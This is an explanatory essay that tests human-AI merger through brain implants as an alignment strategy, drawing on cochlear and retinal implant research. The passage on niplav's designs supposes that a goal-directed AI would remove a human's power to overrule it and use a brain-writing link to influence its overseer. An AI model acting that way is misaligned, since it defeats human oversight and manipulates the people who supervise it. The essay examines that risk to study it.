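# What brain adaptation to artificial inputs implies for human-AI merger as an alignment strategy

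## The proposal to merge with AI and what it assumes

A merger between people and artificial intelligence (AI) would be a lasting, direct link between a person's brain and an AI system, built to make the two act as one agent. Several prominent technologists, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, have proposed merger as a way for people to keep their place in the world, and perhaps their control over it, once AI surpasses human intelligence. Merger is therefore, in theory, a strategy for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value.

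The link would be a brain-computer interface, a device that records from the nervous system, stimulates it, or does both. Simple ones already exist. Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, put its first human implant into Noland Arbaugh on 28 January 2024, as the journalist Ashlee Vance recounts in *The Merge*. Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, uses it to move a cursor by thought. That is far from thinking jointly with a machine, and the case for merger assumes that better devices can make joint thinking possible.

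### How the proposal took shape

Musk argued for merging with AI at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017. He said that people communicate far more slowly than computers and will become useless as AI spreads unless they can keep up. His remedy was a "high bandwidth interface to the brain" that "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017). The control problem is how people could keep a machine cleverer than themselves doing what they want. Musk saw the bottleneck mainly in how fast people can send information, rather than take it in. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines* gives the figures as about 10 bits a second for someone typing on a phone and a trillion for computers.

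*Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, published by the blogger Tim Urban on Wait But Why on 20 April 2017, sets out the proposal at length, based on conversations with Musk and the Neuralink team. In it, Musk argues that people are already cyborgs, because their phones and laptops act as a third layer on top of the limbic system, which handles emotion and drives, and the cortex, which does the reasoning. People connect to this "digital tertiary layer" through a "tiny straw" of speech and thumb-typing, which limits its use. Language also loses detail, because a speaker has to compress a thought into words and a listener has to rebuild it. Musk says a direct neural interface should improve on this by "many orders of magnitude".

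The safety argument is that a slow link integrates the AI only weakly, leaving it separate, or "other", with goals that may run against human interests. With a fast enough link, Musk tells Wait But Why, the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system, and its conclusions would feel like one's own thoughts. The second argument is that billions of people, each with an AI extension, would check one another, so that no single person or machine could dominate. Musk made the same point in Axios' *Elon Musk*, which quotes the hope for a "democratization of intelligence" alongside a warning about what happened to other primates once humans became much smarter than they were.

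Urban was doubtful because a computer would still think vastly faster than a person, even one with a whole-brain interface. Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but that it was "directionally correct" and there was no better direction to go in.

Altman reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. *The Merge* (Altman, 2017) hardly mentions bandwidth. It argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people should want to be "one team" with the machines, and that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative is for humanity to serve as a "biological bootloader" and fade away (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system). Altman counted both electrodes and a close friendship with a chatbot as ways to merge. In a reply, the software writer Hudson (2017) pointed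 out that the argument "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them".

Altman thought the merge had already begun. As evidence, he wrote in the essay that "our phones control us", that feeds determine how people feel, and that search engines decide what they think. This is odd support for a hopeful conclusion, because if this is an early merger, the influence runs mostly from the machine to the person.

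Musk has repeated the bandwidth argument ever since. In August 2024 he said that for an AI that communicates at terabits a second, waiting for a person is "like talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024). That month he also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a person averages under one bit a second over a whole day, according to muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*. On 23 September 2026 he told Chinese state television that human bandwidth peaks at about 100 bits a second and that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment of people and machines, according to *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Two weeks later his emphasis seemed to shift. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes Musk recasting the bootloader idea, long a warning, as a possible form of human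 success if superintelligence spreads beyond Earth. This is hard to reconcile with a programme for keeping people in the partnership.

A company is now working on the kind of merger Altman's essay described. Merge Labs launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others, and plans to reach the brain with ultrasound and proteins rather than wires in the tissue. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says Altman is a co-founder "in a personal capacity". The stated purpose is now to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and the announcement does not claim that the devices would keep AI under control. Alex Blania, another co-founder, said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that such a device matters as much as artificial general intelligence because it would make the technology "meaningful to us".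 This is a reason to want an interface, but it does not show that one would make AI safer.

Some writers still hold the older hope. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expresses doubt that people will keep a collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines. In July 2026 Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain signals, recorded without surgery, into text. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) gives a scenario for how the technology might develop. In 2027 a headband picks up a user's confusion over a badly labelled chart, and an AI agent fixes the labels. By 2030 AI companies train their models to take in encoded thoughts directly, and work has begun on sending signals back to the brain. By 2035 the AI is "a natural extension of me".

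### Bits, capacity and usable rate

All these claims turn on rates of information, and it is easy to slide from one kind of rate to another.

A bit is the information needed to settle one choice between two equally likely options, such as heads or tails on a fair coin. Choosing among eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three two-way choices single one out, and choosing among *N* such options takes log₂ *N* bits. Someone who picks one of 32 equally likely symbols twice a second therefore expresses 10 bits a second. Predictable choices carry less information, so a "u" after a "q" in English text adds almost none.

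An interface can read, by recording activity from the nervous system, or write, by stimulating it. A cochlear implant writes by turning sound into electrical pulses in the inner ear. Arbaugh's implant reads, and software called a decoder turns the recorded activity into cursor movements. A merger would need both reading and writing. A channel is an independent path for signals, such as an electrode, although electrodes that sit close together may not work independently.

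Interface capacity is the amount of signal a device can record or deliver each second, whether or not the person can use it. The usable rate, which is how much the person can take in and act on or deliberately express each second, can be far lower. An implant with 1,000 electrodes that samples each one 20,000 times a second at 10 bits per sample has a capacity of 200 million bits a second. If its owner uses it to pick two symbols a second from a set of 32, the usable rate is 10 bits a second. Doubling the electrodes would double the capacity, but it might raise the usable rate only a little, by making the decoder more accurate, or not at all.

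Musk's figures for people are 10 bits a second for typing, 100 at peak and less than one averaged over a whole day. All three are usable rates, and they don't contradict one another because they measure different things. The figure for computers, a trillion bits a second, is a capacity. It is ten billion times the peak human rate, and would still be ten million times higher if an implant made people a thousand times faster. The argument for merger therefore has to be that a faster human is worth having in the loop even though people won't catch up.

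Urban's own account on Wait But Why also reproduces a graph by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf that puts human thinking at 30 bits a second. If that were right, an interface that captured every thought perfectly would be only three times as fast as Musk's phone typist. Researchers have since measured human behaviour much more carefully, but the graph illustrates that the bottleneck may be inside the brain.

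### What merging is supposed to do

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long distinguished three ways in which brain-computer interfaces might matter for AI. They could enhance people by sharpening their thinking or giving them new senses, or they could allow people to merge with AI systems. They could also aid alignment research, for instance by recording how a person's brain reacts to an AI's answers and using the recordings as training data, which would be a richer signal than a thumbs-up. Aiding research requires only reading brain activity, while enhancement and merger also require writing to the brain. Long thought merger would take breakthroughs in implant surgery and materials. So if recordings from a headband helped train a better chatbot, that would not be evidence that merger works.

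Merger is the most publicized of the three, but it has been explained the least. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for an account of how joining a brain to an AI would make the AI safe, and found none. The most thorough argument available, Urban's, did not make clear how the merging would work. To niplav, it seemed worrying that a whole company was based on a vision with "no clearly articulated path to success".

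So niplav tried to supply the missing designs. In one, the AI proposes outcomes and the person's brain signals how desirable each is. But brains probably don't hold a list of ultimate values, separate from habits and plans, that a machine could read. In another, a person takes over the part of the AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, while the machine handles the short term. The person would then slow the system down, and rivals who leave people out may win. In a third, the person can overrule the AI. But an AI pursuing its own goal would then have a reason to remove that power, and if the link can write to the brain, the AI would also have a way to influence the person who holds it.

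On this view, the remaining benefit is mostly faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give feedback, inspect a model or reject a plan, and an implant would let them do so more quickly. If the implant doubled the speed of supervision, an AI that became twice as capable would cancel the gain. The objection is that merging adds little safety if the AI is already aligned and, if it isn't, connects a brain to something with reasons to work around it. Writing the arguments down made niplav favour interface research somewhat more, by a factor of perhaps 1.5, but not enough to prefer it to other alignment work.

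Bashkansky's scenes from 2027 and 2030 give a partial answer by showing a mechanism. In them, the AI serves people better because it has a clearer idea of what they want. That would help with an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but not obviously with one that understands them and pursues something else, which was Musk's worry in 2017.

An advocate can reply to the dilemma that people should form the link while the AI is still weak. Musk told Urban that superintelligence should not get too far ahead of "a merged brain-computer interface". If the AI then became more capable within the partnership, relying on human judgement at every stage, it would never have been a separate agent with a reason to escape. Nobody has shown that AI systems would develop this way, but the idea is coherent, and it is the most charitable reading of the comparison with the cortex and the limbic system.

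### Six premises

The strongest form of the argument depends on six claims, which the following sections test. It does not require people to match machines, or merger to solve every problem.

1. **Brains can use artificial signals.** Urban pointed to people with cochlear, retinal and deep brain implants as the first steps on the staircase. Those devices carry sound, light or a steadying pulse, however, and a merger would have to carry something closer to ideas.

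2. **Adults can learn to use them.** The people who would supervise AI are grown up. The argument therefore relies on adult plasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections and responses with experience, and it is in trouble if the learning depends on a sensitive period, a stretch of early life in which experience shapes a brain system far more than it can later.

3. **A wider channel raises the usable rate.** If fingers and tongues are the bottleneck, bypassing them should help a great deal. If the limit lies in perceiving, deciding or forming an intention, more electrodes will mostly add capacity that no one can use.

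4. **A higher usable rate improves supervision.** Supervision means understanding what an AI is doing, judging whether it is acceptable, and being able to correct or stop it. Speed plainly helps with the stopping. Whether it helps with the understanding is less clear, especially when the AI reasons in concepts that no person has.

5. **Influence runs from the person to the machine.** A link that writes to the brain can steer its owner. The safety case needs human intentions to shape the AI more than the AI shapes human intentions, and it needs this to hold even when the AI is the more capable partner.

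6. **All this can arrive in time.** In 2017 Musk guessed that people without disabilities would be able to use such an interface in eight to ten years, which means by 2027 at the latest. In September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), a Chinese news portal's report of the state television interview, Musk conceded that present devices fall far short of the information rates the plan calls for. Blania expects Merge Labs' approach to take "many years".

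The proposal depends on every premise, so strong support for one does not make up for the failure of another. For example, implants that restored hearing perfectly would support the first premise but provide no evidence for the fifth.

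## How the brain learns to hear through a cochlear implant

Cochlear implants are the best evidence there is for the first two premises, that brains can use artificial signals and that adults can learn to use them, although the hearing they restore is imperfect. They are also far more common than other devices that replace a sense organ. Banerjee, Saddler and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants*, count more than a million in use, against fewer than a thousand retinal implants. Adults who lost their hearing late in life often go from recognising about one word in eight to recognising half or more within a year. This improvement is explained partly by the device and partly by what these people already know about speech.

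### From microphone to nerve

In a healthy ear, sound vibrates a membrane that runs the length of the cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear. High notes move the membrane most near the entrance and low notes near the far end. Hair cells along it turn the movement into nerve signals, so the brain can tell pitch partly from which nerve fibres are active. In most deaf people the hair cells have failed but at least some of the nerve fibres survive, and an implant stimulates those fibres directly.

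A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor splits it into frequency bands. *Overcoming the Challenge of Singing Among Cochlear Implant Users* (Younan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that current devices use between 12 and 22 bands. From each band the processor keeps the envelope, the slow rise and fall in loudness, and mostly discards the fine structure, the much faster oscillation within it. It compresses the envelope into the narrow range of currents that the nerve can use. In one manufacturer's devices, audiologists set the weakest current at a tenth of the strongest that the user finds comfortable.

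Each envelope controls the strength of a train of electrical pulses at one electrode. A surgeon threads the electrodes into the cochlea on a thin array, and the deepest ones receive the lowest frequencies. In a widely used scheme called ACE, each channel runs at about 900 pulses a second. The processor staggers the pulses so currents from different electrodes interfere less, and in each cycle it stimulates only the electrodes whose bands hold the most energy, perhaps eight out of 20.

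These few electrodes stand in for about 3,500 hair cells. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* estimates that those cells give a healthy ear 50 to 100 independent channels. Banerjee's team simulated a healthy ear with 32,000 nerve fibres, or nearly 1,500 for every electrode in a 22-electrode implant.

Even with 22 electrodes, the brain receives fewer than 22 separate channels, because the signals from neighbouring electrodes blur together. The nerve cells lie in the bony core of the cochlea, some way from the array. Among 185 recipients with scans in *Predictors of Early and Long‐Term Sound Quality Ratings in Adult Cochlear Implant*, the average gap was 0.8 millimetres. Most implants also return the current through a contact outside the cochlea, so it spreads widely. Carlyon and Goehring explain in *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first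 Century* (2021) that each electrode carries one frequency band, but each nerve cell responds to many electrodes. Neighbouring electrodes therefore excite many of the same cells, which makes it hard for the brain to tell their signals apart.

### How many channels get through

People can understand speech through very few channels. In *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues* (1995), Shannon, Zeng and colleagues simulated an implant for eight people with normal hearing. They split recorded speech into one to four frequency bands and replaced each band with noise at the same frequencies, varying its loudness to follow the band's envelope. This kept the rhythm of the speech in each band but removed all finer detail about frequency. The listeners had eight to ten hours to get used to the sounds, without being told which answers were right. With only three bands, they recognised about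 90% of the words in simple sentences.

Two bands conveyed over 90% of the information about voicing, which separates "b" from "p", and manner, which separates "b" from "m". Place of articulation, which separates "b" from "d", depends more on frequency, and listeners kept getting better at recognizing it as the team added bands.

Those listeners had healthy ears and listened in a quiet room. In *recognition of sentences in noise by normal hearing listeners*, people needed more channels than in quiet when the simulated implant speech was only slightly louder than the background noise, though 12 channels gave them a high level of understanding.

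In *Speech recognition in noise as a function of the number of spectral channels*, Friesen, Shannon and colleagues (2001) tested 19 adults with cochlear implants. They reprogrammed each device so that fewer electrodes carried the whole frequency range. In one four-electrode setting, for example, a single electrode took the output of five bands while the electrodes next to it were off. Recognition of vowels and consonants stopped improving at about seven electrodes, even though ten of the participants had 20 working electrodes. Recognition of words and sentences showed a marginal further gain between seven and ten. The users with the weakest speech recognition gained nothing beyond four. Five people with normal hearing, who listened to a simulation, kept improving up to at least 20 channels.

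The implant users had no time to practise with the reduced settings. That should have favoured the full set of electrodes, which was closest to their everyday setting, so lack of practice can't explain the plateau.

The comparison also suggests that implant users are limited mainly by the connection between the electrodes and the nerve. With up to seven channels, the best users did about as well as normal-hearing listeners given the same number, so their brains were making good use of the signals they received. People with healthy ears could use many more than seven channels.

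If so, moving the electrodes closer to the nerve should raise it, and this is what happened. *Speech recognition as a function of the number of channels in perimodiolar electrode recipients* (Berg, Noble and colleagues, 2019) tested 30 adults whose curved arrays sat close to the core of the cochlea. Their understanding of words and sentences in quiet improved between eight and 16 channels. In a related comparison, the extra channels helped less the further the electrodes lay from the core. *Speech recognition with cochlear implants as a function of the number of channels* (Berg, Noble and colleagues, 2020) tested 18 adults whose arrays were either straight or had moved into the wrong chamber of the cochlea. Their scores levelled off at eight to ten channels, much as in 2001. Straight arrays are common, and 63% of the recipients in the sound-quality cohort had one.

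This is mildly encouraging for the merger argument. A device with 20 electrodes that works as if it had only eight has far more capacity than its owner can use, and placing the electrodes better makes more of that capacity usable. But the extra channels only recover detail that a healthy ear delivers, so they do not show that a person could take in more than natural hearing provides.

### The first year

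When an audiologist first switches the implant on, some people can follow a little speech and many can follow almost none. Speech test scores rise over the following months. Távora-Vieira, Wedekind and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced age is not a predictor for cochlear implantation outcomes in adults*, followed 242 people who had lost their hearing after learning to speak. The sound-quality cohort had 339 adults, 96% of whom had also lost their hearing after learning to speak. Both groups repeated single words in quiet, which is hard because there is no sentence to provide context. The table gives the average share of words each group got right.

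| Time since activation | Távora-Vieira and colleagues | *Predictors of Early and Long‐Term Sound Quality Ratings in Adult Cochlear Implant* |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| 1 month | – | 33.5% |
| 3 months | 53.9% | – |
| 6 months | 58.9% | 46.2% |
| 12 months | 62.6% | 50.8% |

Not everyone took every test, so the averages compare slightly different sets of people. Even so, most of the gain clearly came in the first three to six months, and little seems to follow after a year. *Longitudinal Cochlear Implant Outcomes in Danish Adults* cites Ma and colleagues' results from another group, which were 9.8% before surgery, 60.0% at one year and 60.3% at two.

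Individual results vary widely, with scores in the larger cohort ranging from 0 to 90% at 12 months. Age explains little of this variation, although people deaf from birth are a different case. Távora-Vieira's participants over 75 averaged 58.6% at one year and those under 60 averaged 65.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. How well the implant connects to the auditory nerve probably explains more. *Early Spectral Resolution Predicts Later Speech Recognition in Adult Cochlear Implant Recipients*, which draws on 531 implanted ears, links later speech scores to how finely users could distinguish frequency patterns early on. Laboratory studies may also overstate how well implants work because, in Carlyon and Goehring's experience, people who hear very poorly through an implant rarely volunteer for long experiments.

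Brain recordings show a similar time course. In *Longitudinal adaptations in neural and behavioral systems following hearing restoration using cochlear implants*, Mo, Alain and Dimitrijevic (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 19 adults, who had lived with hearing loss for 26 years on average, when their implants were activated and three, six and 12 months later. The participants listened to an audiobook, sometimes while other stories played from the sides. The researchers measured how closely brain activity followed the rise and fall of the speech. This tracking grew stronger for six months and then levelled off. It grew much more for the story people were trying to follow than for the ones they were ignoring, so the change was probably not just a general increase in the brain's response to sound.

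People's sentence scores tended to rise as their tracking did. But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tests.

Much of the learning happens through everyday listening, and deliberate practice seems to add to it. Carlyon and Goehring describe an older experiment in which ten users with poor to moderate scores practised telling words apart for an hour a day, five days a week, for a month. Their scores rose by 14 percentage points on vowels and 16 on consonants, in tests using voices they had not trained with. Most training studies, including this one, lack a convincing placebo, such as an equally demanding programme that should not help. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Electrical Dynamic Range and Speech Perception Outcomes* provides more recent but even weaker evidence. It reviewed the records of 36 users and found better speech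 recognition in those who had had speech therapy (*p* = 0.044). With so few people and no random assignment, the difference could easily reflect who seeks therapy.

### Noise and music

Speech scores in quiet overstate how well people hear with an implant in everyday life. Goehring, Archer-Boyd and colleagues write in *The effect of increased channel interaction on speech perception with cochlear implants* (2021) that most implant users don't understand speech well when other sounds interfere. After a year, Távora-Vieira's participants still needed speech to be about 9 decibels above the noise, or roughly eight times as powerful, to understand half the words. This was hardly better than before surgery, although only ten people completed the test at every stage.

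Other results are more favourable. *State-of-the-Art on the Impact of Bimodal Acoustic Stimulation on Speech Perception* summarises a study by Kelsall of 100 adults, who gained 32 percentage points on average for sentences in noise. Mo and colleagues also found improvement in noise, up to about six months. Most users probably get better at understanding speech in noise, but they remain far from normal.

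Engineers have had more success cleaning up the sound than getting more of it to the nerve. In early trials covered by Carlyon and Goehring's review, adaptive directional microphones let users cope with 3.7 to 16 decibels more noise, as long as the noise came from a different direction than the speech. New ways of turning sound into pulses usually gained no more than one or two decibels.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated how well anyone could recognise words using the signal from present implants. They simulated the nerve's response to an implant and trained artificial neural networks to recognise words from it until the networks stopped improving. These networks still tolerated 7.9 decibels less noise than networks trained on a simulated healthy ear. The best human implant users came close to the networks trained on the implant signal. This suggests that some people already extract nearly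 everything useful from the signal, and that further practice would not give them normal hearing.

Narrowing the spread of current in the simulation recovered three to four decibels, but real users have gained less. The usual method returns the current through the electrodes on either side, which confines it to a smaller region. Speech tests of this method have shown small benefits or none. The confined current sounds faint, so researchers have to turn it up, and the stronger current again reaches more distant nerve cells. People have also typically tried the method for a single session, whereas the networks were trained until more training no longer helped.

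Cochlear implants convey music less well than speech. Adult users can tell two notes apart only when they differ by about three semitones, according to Younan and colleagues, while people with normal hearing can detect a difference of less than one. Since many melodies move in steps of one or two semitones, tunes become hard to recognise. Users also confuse instruments from different families and often miss emotion in a voice. They hear rhythm fairly well because the envelope carries it.

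The missing detail is again the cause. Recognising pitch from the pattern of frequencies takes an estimated 32 to 64 non-overlapping channels, according to the guinea pig study, but implants provide perhaps eight. Pulse timing is a poor substitute, because users become much worse at hearing changes in pulse rate above about 300 pulses a second. Many of these people knew and loved music before they went deaf and presumably still know the tunes, but that knowledge can't help much when the signal lacks the detail that distinguishes one tune from another.

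### Why speech comes back

A cochlear implant conveys enough detail for listeners to tell spoken words apart. A person who knows 50,000 words needs fewer than 16 bits of information to identify one, even if all are equally likely. In a real sentence they need less, because context makes some words more likely than others. The implant only has to supply enough clues for the listener to pick out a word they already know, without conveying its meaning or how it used to sound.

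The adult has to learn how the new clues correspond to familiar speech sounds. Experiments with normal-hearing people isolate this kind of learning because their ears and nerves are healthy. Carlyon and Goehring describe studies in which such listeners trained on speech reduced to bands of noise and then improved on words that were not in the training. Memorising the training words could not have produced that improvement, so the listeners must have learned something general about how the distorted sounds map onto ordinary speech. Mo and colleagues explain their recordings in a similar way. They suggest that the implant's signal at first matches the brain's stored speech patterns badly, and following it takes effort. As the match improves, people can give more of their attention to picking out the right speaker.

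Banerjee's networks provide a rough test of this idea. A network trained on a healthy ear recognised almost nothing when it first received implant signals, and it did better when the team let more of its processing stages relearn. Earlier training on normal hearing helped when only the later stages could relearn, but made little difference when every stage could. If the early stages of an adult brain also change little, then years of ordinary hearing are part of the reason these adults do so well. The analogy is loose, however, because some people understand a little speech on the first day, which the network could not do.

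Changes lower in the auditory system may also contribute. In cats deaf from birth, months of stimulation in adulthood restored midbrain neurons' ability to fire in time with rapid pulses. Some months after activation, human users can also hear pitch keep rising at higher pulse rates than they could at first, although practice and stronger currents might explain this. Carlyon and Goehring conclude that matching new sensations to known speech undoubtedly matters and that more basic sensory changes may well play a part.

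A person in their late seventies can learn within months to follow conversation using a crude signal unlike anything a healthy ear produces. This is encouraging for merger because an interface evidently does not have to imitate nature closely. It can discard most of the original information if it keeps the parts that matter for the task.

But nearly all the people in these cohorts had learned speech through their ears long before surgery. They were learning to connect a new signal to knowledge they already had, and they could check their guesses by whether a sentence made sense and often by watching the speaker's lips. An AI's plan might depend on a concept that no person has. The learner would then have no stored pattern to match the signal to, and would have to form the concept as well as learn to interpret the signal. Cochlear implants provide no evidence that adults can do this through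 electrodes.

A supporter of merger could plausibly reply that the AI would translate its ideas into words or other familiar forms before sending them. The implant results would then apply quite directly. But healthy ears and eyes already take in language, and healthy ears do it better than any present implant. The supporter would have to argue that electrodes could deliver language faster than the senses can, or deliver something language cannot express, and cochlear implants have done neither.

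## How people see through retinal and cortical implants

A visual implant turns a picture, usually from a camera, into electrical pulses. It delivers them either to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, or to the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. People who had gone blind have used these devices to see spots of light, crude shapes and, in the best case so far, printed words, but nobody has regained anything close to normal sight.

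Vision is harder to provide through an implant than speech. A cochlear implant can discard most of the sound because a few channels are enough to tell words apart, but a picture needs many points of light, each in the right place. How well a device can produce these points depends heavily on where it connects. This matters for human-AI merger because a link meant to carry ideas would have to connect well beyond the eye.

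### Where an implant can connect

In a healthy eye, photoreceptors turn light into nerve signals, which pass through bipolar cells to ganglion cells. The long fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve, which carries the signals to a relay deep in the brain and from there to the primary visual cortex, or V1. Each stage reworks the signals. A photoreceptor responds roughly to how much light falls on one point, while a V1 neuron responds best to a more specific feature, such as an edge at a certain angle within a small patch of the view (its receptive field).

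The cause of blindness determines which stages of the visual system an implant can use. Age-related macular degeneration kills photoreceptors but spares many of the retinal cells that process their signals, so an implant can replace the photoreceptors' input and use the remaining retinal processing. If glaucoma has destroyed the ganglion cells or the optic nerve, the implant must stimulate the brain directly.

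The natural signal is harder to imitate at later stages of the visual pathway. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, estimate that seeing a single star probably involves hundreds or thousands of V1 neurons, each responding in its own way. An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip rather than selecting the right neurons, and the person sees a spot or smudge of light called a phosphene. The position of a phosphene is fairly predictable because neighbouring points in the visual field map onto neighbouring patches of V1, but its shape is often hard to predict.

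### Argus II

In 2013, Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, became the first retinal implant approved in the US. Its 60 electrodes sat on the inner surface of the retina and stimulated the ganglion cells of people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease. The current also excited nearby fibres from ganglion cells elsewhere in the retina, so people saw light in places where the device's camera had recorded none.

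Most Argus II users could locate a bright square on a screen more accurately with the device on. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reported acuity as about 20/1,260, which means seeing from 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see from 1,260. A few users could pick out very large, high-contrast letters in tests, though slowly, so Frank Brodie, medical director at the maker of a newer implant, was a little harsh when he told *Retinal Physician* that Argus II users could not distinguish letters "of any size".

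Second Sight stopped making its retinal implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. About 350 people had one. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that users could no longer count on repairs, and that some had lost their artificial sight when a part failed and still had the failed device in their eye. Anyone who relied on an implant to supervise an AI would depend on the implant's maker in the same way.

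### The PRIMA trial

PRIMA is the newer implant, and its results are much better. It is made by Science Corporation, which is led by Neuralink's former president Max Hodak. It is for people with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of macular degeneration that destroys the centre of the retina and leaves the edges working. The implant is a chip two millimetres square and 0.03 millimetres thick, with 378 light-powered pixels. A surgeon slides it under the dead patch. A camera on a pair of glasses records the scene, a pocket computer processes it, and a projector in the glasses beams the result onto the chip in near-infrared light, which the eye can't see. Each pixel turns that light into an electrical pulse that stimulates the bipolar cells above it.

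Holz and colleagues implanted the chip in 38 people, aged 79 on average, at 17 sites in five European countries. Only people with an acuity of 20/320 or worse in the eye to be treated could join. After a year the team tested 32 of them. Of the other six, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable.

The main test was a standard eye chart with five letters per line. The researchers counted a gain of ten letters as meaningful, and 26 of the 32 people tested achieved it (81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64 to 93%). Including estimated results for the six missing people barely changed the figure. With the glasses on, the average gain was 24.5 letters, which means reading letters about a third of the previous size. The average rose to 25.5 when people could choose whether to wear the glasses. Individual results ranged from a loss of 16 letters to a gain of 59.

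Half the participants (19 of 38) had at least one serious adverse event, for a total of 26 events. The most common were raised pressure in the eye (six), tears at the edge of the retina (five) and bleeding beneath it (four). Three people developed a hole in the macula, the central part of the retina, and in two cases surgeons had to move the implant away from it. The researchers classed four events as severe, including a detached retina. Most of the events resulted from the surgery. Twenty-one occurred within two months, and 20 of those resolved within another two. The dead patch of retina also grew faster in the treated eyes, by 8.5 square millimetres compared with 2.5 in the untreated ones, although the treated eyes' natural acuity did not change on average.

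The trial had a single group, and everyone in it knew they had the implant. Science Corporation designed the study and analysed the data. People might have improved through practice with eye charts or by trying harder, but then they should also have improved with the glasses off. They did not, so the device clearly had an effect. Its effect on daily life is less certain. At home, 27 of the 32 could read letters, numbers or words, but a questionnaire about how poor vision affected their lives showed no change. Holz and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect one and that the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little. Nitish Mehta, an eye specialist who took no part in the study, told Retinal Physician that the benefits seem to outweigh the risks in the right patient, but asked for more data.

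Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial* provided some of that in October 2026. The table shows its results alongside the earlier ones from Holz and colleagues.

| Time since surgery | People tested | Average gain with the glasses | Gained at least 10 letters | Gained at least 15 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35 | 16 letters | 57% | – |
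| 12 months | 32 | 24.5 letters | 81% | 78% |
| 36 months | 18 | 29 letters | – | 78% |

PRIMA may be working "better at month 36 than it did at month six", as Hodak said, but the company had vision results for only 18 of the original 38 people, and those who find a device useful are more likely to keep coming back for tests. The safety data, which covered 27 people, are reassuring. There were three further serious events after the first year, and the company attributed none of them to the device alone.

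European regulators approved PRIMA in July 2026, which allows Science Corp to sell the implant in 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*). In the United States, the company is seeking approval through a route for devices that treat small groups of patients.

### What the zoom did and what the brain did

The glasses can magnify the camera's picture up to 12 times before projecting it, and participants could set the zoom during the eye-chart test. Holz and colleagues also measured acuity without zoom or image processing, and the average was 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by pixel size.

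The participants could already see about that well with the surviving edges of their retinas. So the implant alone gave them sight in the middle of their view, where they had had none, but it did not let them read smaller letters than before. The gain on the chart came largely from magnification and contrast enhancement. The smallest print anyone read was 20/42, and a tenfold zoom is enough to reach that from 20/417. But at that zoom, the chip shows only a hundredth of the area it would otherwise cover.

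The trial did not compare PRIMA with a magnifier that needs no surgery, which would be the obvious comparison. Holz and colleagues do cite implantable telescopes, which enlarge the whole view so that the image spills onto healthy retina, whereas PRIMA leaves side vision as it was. The telescopes typically add about 12 letters, half of PRIMA's gain. Comparisons across studies are rough, but this one suggests that sending a magnified image to the central retina improves acuity more than magnification alone.

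Acuity reached the limit set by the chip's pixels, so the brain used nearly all the detail the chip supplied, much as the best cochlear implant users extract nearly everything from their signal. *Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients* describes an earlier trial with five people. Participants could see some bars through the implant and others through their remaining natural sight at the same time, and report the angle of both, so an artificial signal can evidently coexist with a natural one.

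It is harder to say how much of this people had to learn. The average gain rose from 16 letters at six months to 24.5 at 12, so something improved with practice. Brodie told Retinal Physician that patients need a lot of rehabilitation, including learning to hold their gaze so that the projector hits the chip. They also have to learn to work the zoom. Getting better at operating the device could account for the whole rise, without any change in how the brain handles the signal.

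Results from an older retinal implant suggest that seeing through one takes little training. *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* reports on three people with a chip of 1,500 light sensors under the retina. After years of blindness and without a training period, one of them named fruit and cutlery on a table and read whole words in large letters. Cochlear implant users usually need months to reach their best performance. Retinal chip users probably need less training because the chip gives the retina a picture arranged much as the eye would arrange it, so they have less of a new code to learn.

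Most people in the PRIMA trial read letters they couldn't read before. Retinal implants are therefore no longer the outright failure that the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister called them in 2024, in a paper arguing that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second. But the criticism is still partly right, because an acuity of 20/417 is well inside the US definition of legal blindness, which begins at 20/200, and people get past that threshold only with magnification. Reading is also slow. Brodie told the BrightFocus Foundation that patients could read again, but "not fast, not quickly". The projector refreshes 378 pixels 30 times a second, so even if each pixel could only be on or off, the interface could carry over 11,000 bits a second, and slow reading uses a tiny fraction of that.

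### Writing to the visual cortex

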